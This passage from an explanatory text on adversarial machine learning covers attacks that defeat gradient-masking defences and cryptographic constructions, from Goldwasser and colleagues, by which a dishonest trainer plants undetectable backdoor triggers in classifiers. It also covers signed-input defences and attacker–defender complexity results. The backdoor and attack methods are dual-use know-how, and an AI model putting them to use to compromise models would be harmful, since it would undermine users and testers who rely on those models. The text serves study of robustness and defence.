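A defence can also remove a classifier's useful slopes. Suppose it rounds every brightness value to the nearest of 16 levels before the picture enters the network. Most tiny changes disappear in the rounding, so the slopes are zero almost everywhere. But the rounded picture is close to the original, and the network's output still changes gradually as the rounded picture changes.

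Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, broke defences that use rounding by keeping the rounding in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass. The resulting slopes are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but it still works.

This is a form of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a defence's design can cause it, and give an attack for each:

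- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because of an operation such as rounding. The attacker replaces that operation with a smooth approximation, usually only in the backward pass.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary because the defence randomly alters the picture or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that run many rounds of computation in sequence. The attacker describes the input with different variables, chosen so that the slopes no longer have to pass through those rounds.

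"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed, without proof, to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of them, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The remaining two defences trained on adversarial examples and kept 47% and 15% accuracy, the second against perturbations half as large. The attacks used between 100 and 10,000 steps. Masking can therefore make an attack longer, but even 10,000 steps are far fewer than an exhaustive search would need.

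Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking. For example, a one-step attack may outperform a many-step attack, or a gradient-free attack may outperform a gradient-based one. Researchers then began treating a defence that showed none of the five signs as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases, so passing the checklist is weak evidence that a defence is free of masking.

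The 2018 count covers a single conference, so it doesn't show how common masking is among newer defences. Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion Defense, the two score-distorting defences from 2026, still hide feedback from the attacker. A white-box attacker could ignore the distortion and take gradients of the underlying network.

### A trigger made of parities

To make the search as hard as guessing a key, a designer has to ensure that no approximation of the function gives the attacker useful slopes again. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this for backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let a model's trainer change its output on any input. The paper starts with a simple version that uses parities.

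In an ImageNet-sized example, a dishonest trainer divides the picture's 150,528 values into 128 groups of 1,176, shifts the values so that some are positive and some negative, and chooses a secret bit for each group. The trigger fires if the parity of the signs in every group matches that group's secret bit. When it fires, the sign of one chosen value determines which of two labels the network gives; otherwise the network works as before.

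An ordinary picture sets off the trigger with probability 2^-128. Someone who knows the secret bits can set it off by changing the sign of at most one value per group, plus the value that selects the label. That is at most 129 values, or less than 0.1% of the picture. Each change can be small because a group has 1,176 values, and usually at least one is close to zero.

A query-only attacker can't tell how close a guess is to the trigger. As with AES keys, a picture with 127 of the 128 groups correct looks no better than one with 64 correct. The slopes don't help either, because the network computes the parities with step functions, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Finding the trigger by trial and error is about as hard as guessing a 128-bit key.

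A white-box attacker can read the secret bits from the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues add that someone without the weights could learn to use the trigger by collecting enough triggered inputs. So even removing the slopes completely may not stop an attacker who understands how the function works.

### A trigger made of signatures

To stop white-box attackers too, Goldwasser and colleagues replace the parities with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing any message and a public key that lets anyone check a signature but not produce one.

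The model contains only the verification key. It treats reserved bits of the input as a signature and the rest as a message that includes the key holder's chosen label. The model outputs that label if the signature is valid and otherwise runs the original classifier. With a 512-bit signature stored in the lowest bits of an ImageNet picture, the key holder would change at most 513 values by one brightness level each.

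The construction assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, a polynomial-time attacker who has all the weights but not the signing key can't find any input on which the altered model and the original differ. Seeing triggered versions of inputs they choose doesn't help the attacker trigger new ones.

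The guarantee covers every efficient method, including those that defeat gradient masking. For example, an attacker could replace the signature check with a smooth approximation and follow its slopes. But finding a valid signature this way would be forgery, which the assumption rules out.

The original classifier's ordinary adversarial examples remain as easy to find as before. If the original had none, every input to the altered model would still have an adversarial example nearby, but nobody without the key could find one efficiently. The model's gradient would still be easy to compute, but attacking the model would be as hard as forging a signature. Nobody has such an original for photographs, since even the best defended image classifiers have many ordinary adversarial examples.

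Someone who inspects the weights might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction for a simpler model that applies cosines to random weighted sums of the input. The trainer draws the random weights from a doctored distribution, so that adding one secret list of numbers to any input flips the sign of every cosine.

If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case, then no efficient algorithm can tell the doctored weights from normal ones, even with the full model and the training data. Cosines have ordinary slopes, but under the same assumption an efficient attacker can't use them to find the secret list, because finding it would expose the doctoring. However, anyone who sees one input before and after the trigger is added can recover the trigger by subtracting one version from the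 other, and then reuse it.

This is also a problem for honest testers. If a training method produced perfectly robust models, a dishonest trainer could make a copy in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish the copy from a robust model. So even a strong attack that fails can't prove that a model is robust.

### Signed inputs

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, use signatures to protect a classifier. Every input arrives with a signature and the verification key needed to check it. The protected classifier first checks the signature and, if the check fails, rejects the input without giving a label. Otherwise, an ordinary and possibly fragile classifier labels the input.

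An attacker who alters the content needs a new signature and can't forge one. The attacker could instead replace the verification key with one whose signing key they know. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, which spreads it over so many bits that replacing it would require more changes than the attacker is allowed.

The proof covers attackers who run in polynomial time and change no more than a fixed share of the bits. It assumes one-way functions that take exponential time to invert, because the signatures must be short. An attacker with unlimited computing power could still succeed with few changes by finding an ordinary adversarial example and then trying every possible signature for it.

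For photographs, this protection would reject every altered picture, including one that somebody has harmlessly brightened, and the classifier itself would be no more robust than before. A camera could sign its pictures, but it would also sign a picture of a road sign with an attacker's misleading sticker on it. Garg and colleagues have a second construction that always gives a label, but it works only for an artificial task whose label depends on whether the input carries a valid signature. They leave open whether anything similar is possible for natural tasks such as image classification.

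They also prove a converse. If a classifier resists efficient attackers noticeably better than unlimited ones, on a task whose inputs a program can generate efficiently, then some problems in NP (problems whose solutions are easy to check) must be hard on average and not just in rare cases. Proving such a gap without assumptions would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. Because that question is still open, confidence in this kind of classifier would have to rest on an unproven assumption, as confidence in AES does.

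### When the defender has the harder problem

Cryptographic hardness can also make defense harder while the attack stays easy. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) considered four possible reasons every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They argued against the explanation that it takes too much data by proving that, under standard conditions on the data, a fairly small number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists and computing power is unlimited.

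"Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints" constructs a task that is easy to learn in the ordinary way but takes exponentially many queries to learn robustly with any method that uses only averages over the data, including standard gradient training. Similar limits apply to learning parity functions.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, gave a simpler task, distinguishing random strings of bits from a generator's output, which only looks random. The generator uses a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can classify the strings efficiently, and a classifier exists that tolerates changes about as large as the strings themselves. If recognising squares in arithmetic modulo N is hard, no polynomial-time learner without the primes does much better than chance.

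They then add one input value that reveals the label. An ordinary learner can now reach high accuracy by relying on that value, but an attacker can fool the resulting classifier by changing the value slightly, and could find this change with a single gradient. A robust classifier exists and runs quickly, but the defender has no efficient way to learn it.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compares the attacker's and the defender's problems for ReLU networks in general. The attacker must decide whether some perturbation changes the label, which Marro and Lombardi prove is NP-complete, extending the earlier result on verification. The defender must decide whether some set of weights exists for which no perturbation changes the label. This problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even if the network has to be robust on only one input. Theorists generally believe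 that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems would stay hard even with a machine that solved NP problems instantly.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this difference helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. But the proofs concern the worst case and use networks built to compute logical formulas. They also depend on restricting which weights the defender may choose, because otherwise the defender could set all the weights to zero and the network would give every input the same label.

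Their own experiments show that trained networks can be far from the worst case. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they computed the exact distance to the nearest wrongly labelled input and compared it with the best result from seven standard attacks. The best result overestimated the distance by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. Since the worst-case result for attackers is such a poor guide to these networks, the one for defenders may be a poor guide too.

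In theory, the defender can also have the advantage. Marro and Lombardi propose a defence called Counter-Attack, which runs its own attack on each input before accepting the model's label. If that attack is exact, no perturbation within the budget can evade the defence, and finding a larger one that does is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. But running the defence is NP-hard, so each label might take a very long time.

### Why ordinary classifiers are not like ciphers

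A classifier can label new inputs correctly only if inputs similar to its training examples mostly get the same labels. By this argument, an ordinary classifier can't have a cipher's avalanche effect and still generalise.

A classifier that copied the avalanche effect would be easy to attack. If any small change to a picture produced an unrelated label, about half of all random small changes would change the label with two classes, and almost all of them would with a thousand. Parity is fragile for the same reason, since a small change to the input can flip its output. A defender needs labels that stay the same around every ordinary picture, with no graded feedback that an attacker could follow to any exceptions.

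Generalisation does not rule out such functions. The signature-based model of Goldwasser and colleagues generalises as well as the original because the two differ only on inputs that almost never occur naturally. The requirement that similar inputs get similar labels applies to typical inputs and barely constrains these rare ones.

The argument is more convincing about ordinary adversarial examples. A classifier that generalises has large regions that each have a single label, and an attacker can find the boundaries between them without using slopes. Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump do this by moving from one photograph towards another until the label changes. If the attacker repeatedly halves the interval containing the change, twenty queries locate a boundary to within a millionth of the distance between the photographs. Adding a signature-based trigger does not move these boundaries.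 Requiring signed inputs stops the attacker from using them, but only because the classifier then refuses to label slightly altered pictures.

However, a classifier can generalise without having a boundary close to every picture, so the argument explains why boundaries are easy to find but not why such small perturbations reach them. A rule that gives similar inputs similar labels isn't always learnable, either. In the task by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, no efficient learner can find the robust classifier, even though it gives nearby strings the same label.

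Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a model with outputs between −1 and 1 can be accurate without cipher-like behaviour if the correct answers and the data vary smoothly enough. Averaging the model's output over random points around each input gives a function that is almost as accurate and changes very little over distances well below a chosen radius σ. This takes only a fixed number of runs per input, and it neutralises even a secret trigger if the trigger's perturbations are small enough. But a larger σ lowers accuracy, and a dishonest trainer who knows σ in advance can design a trigger with larger perturbations.
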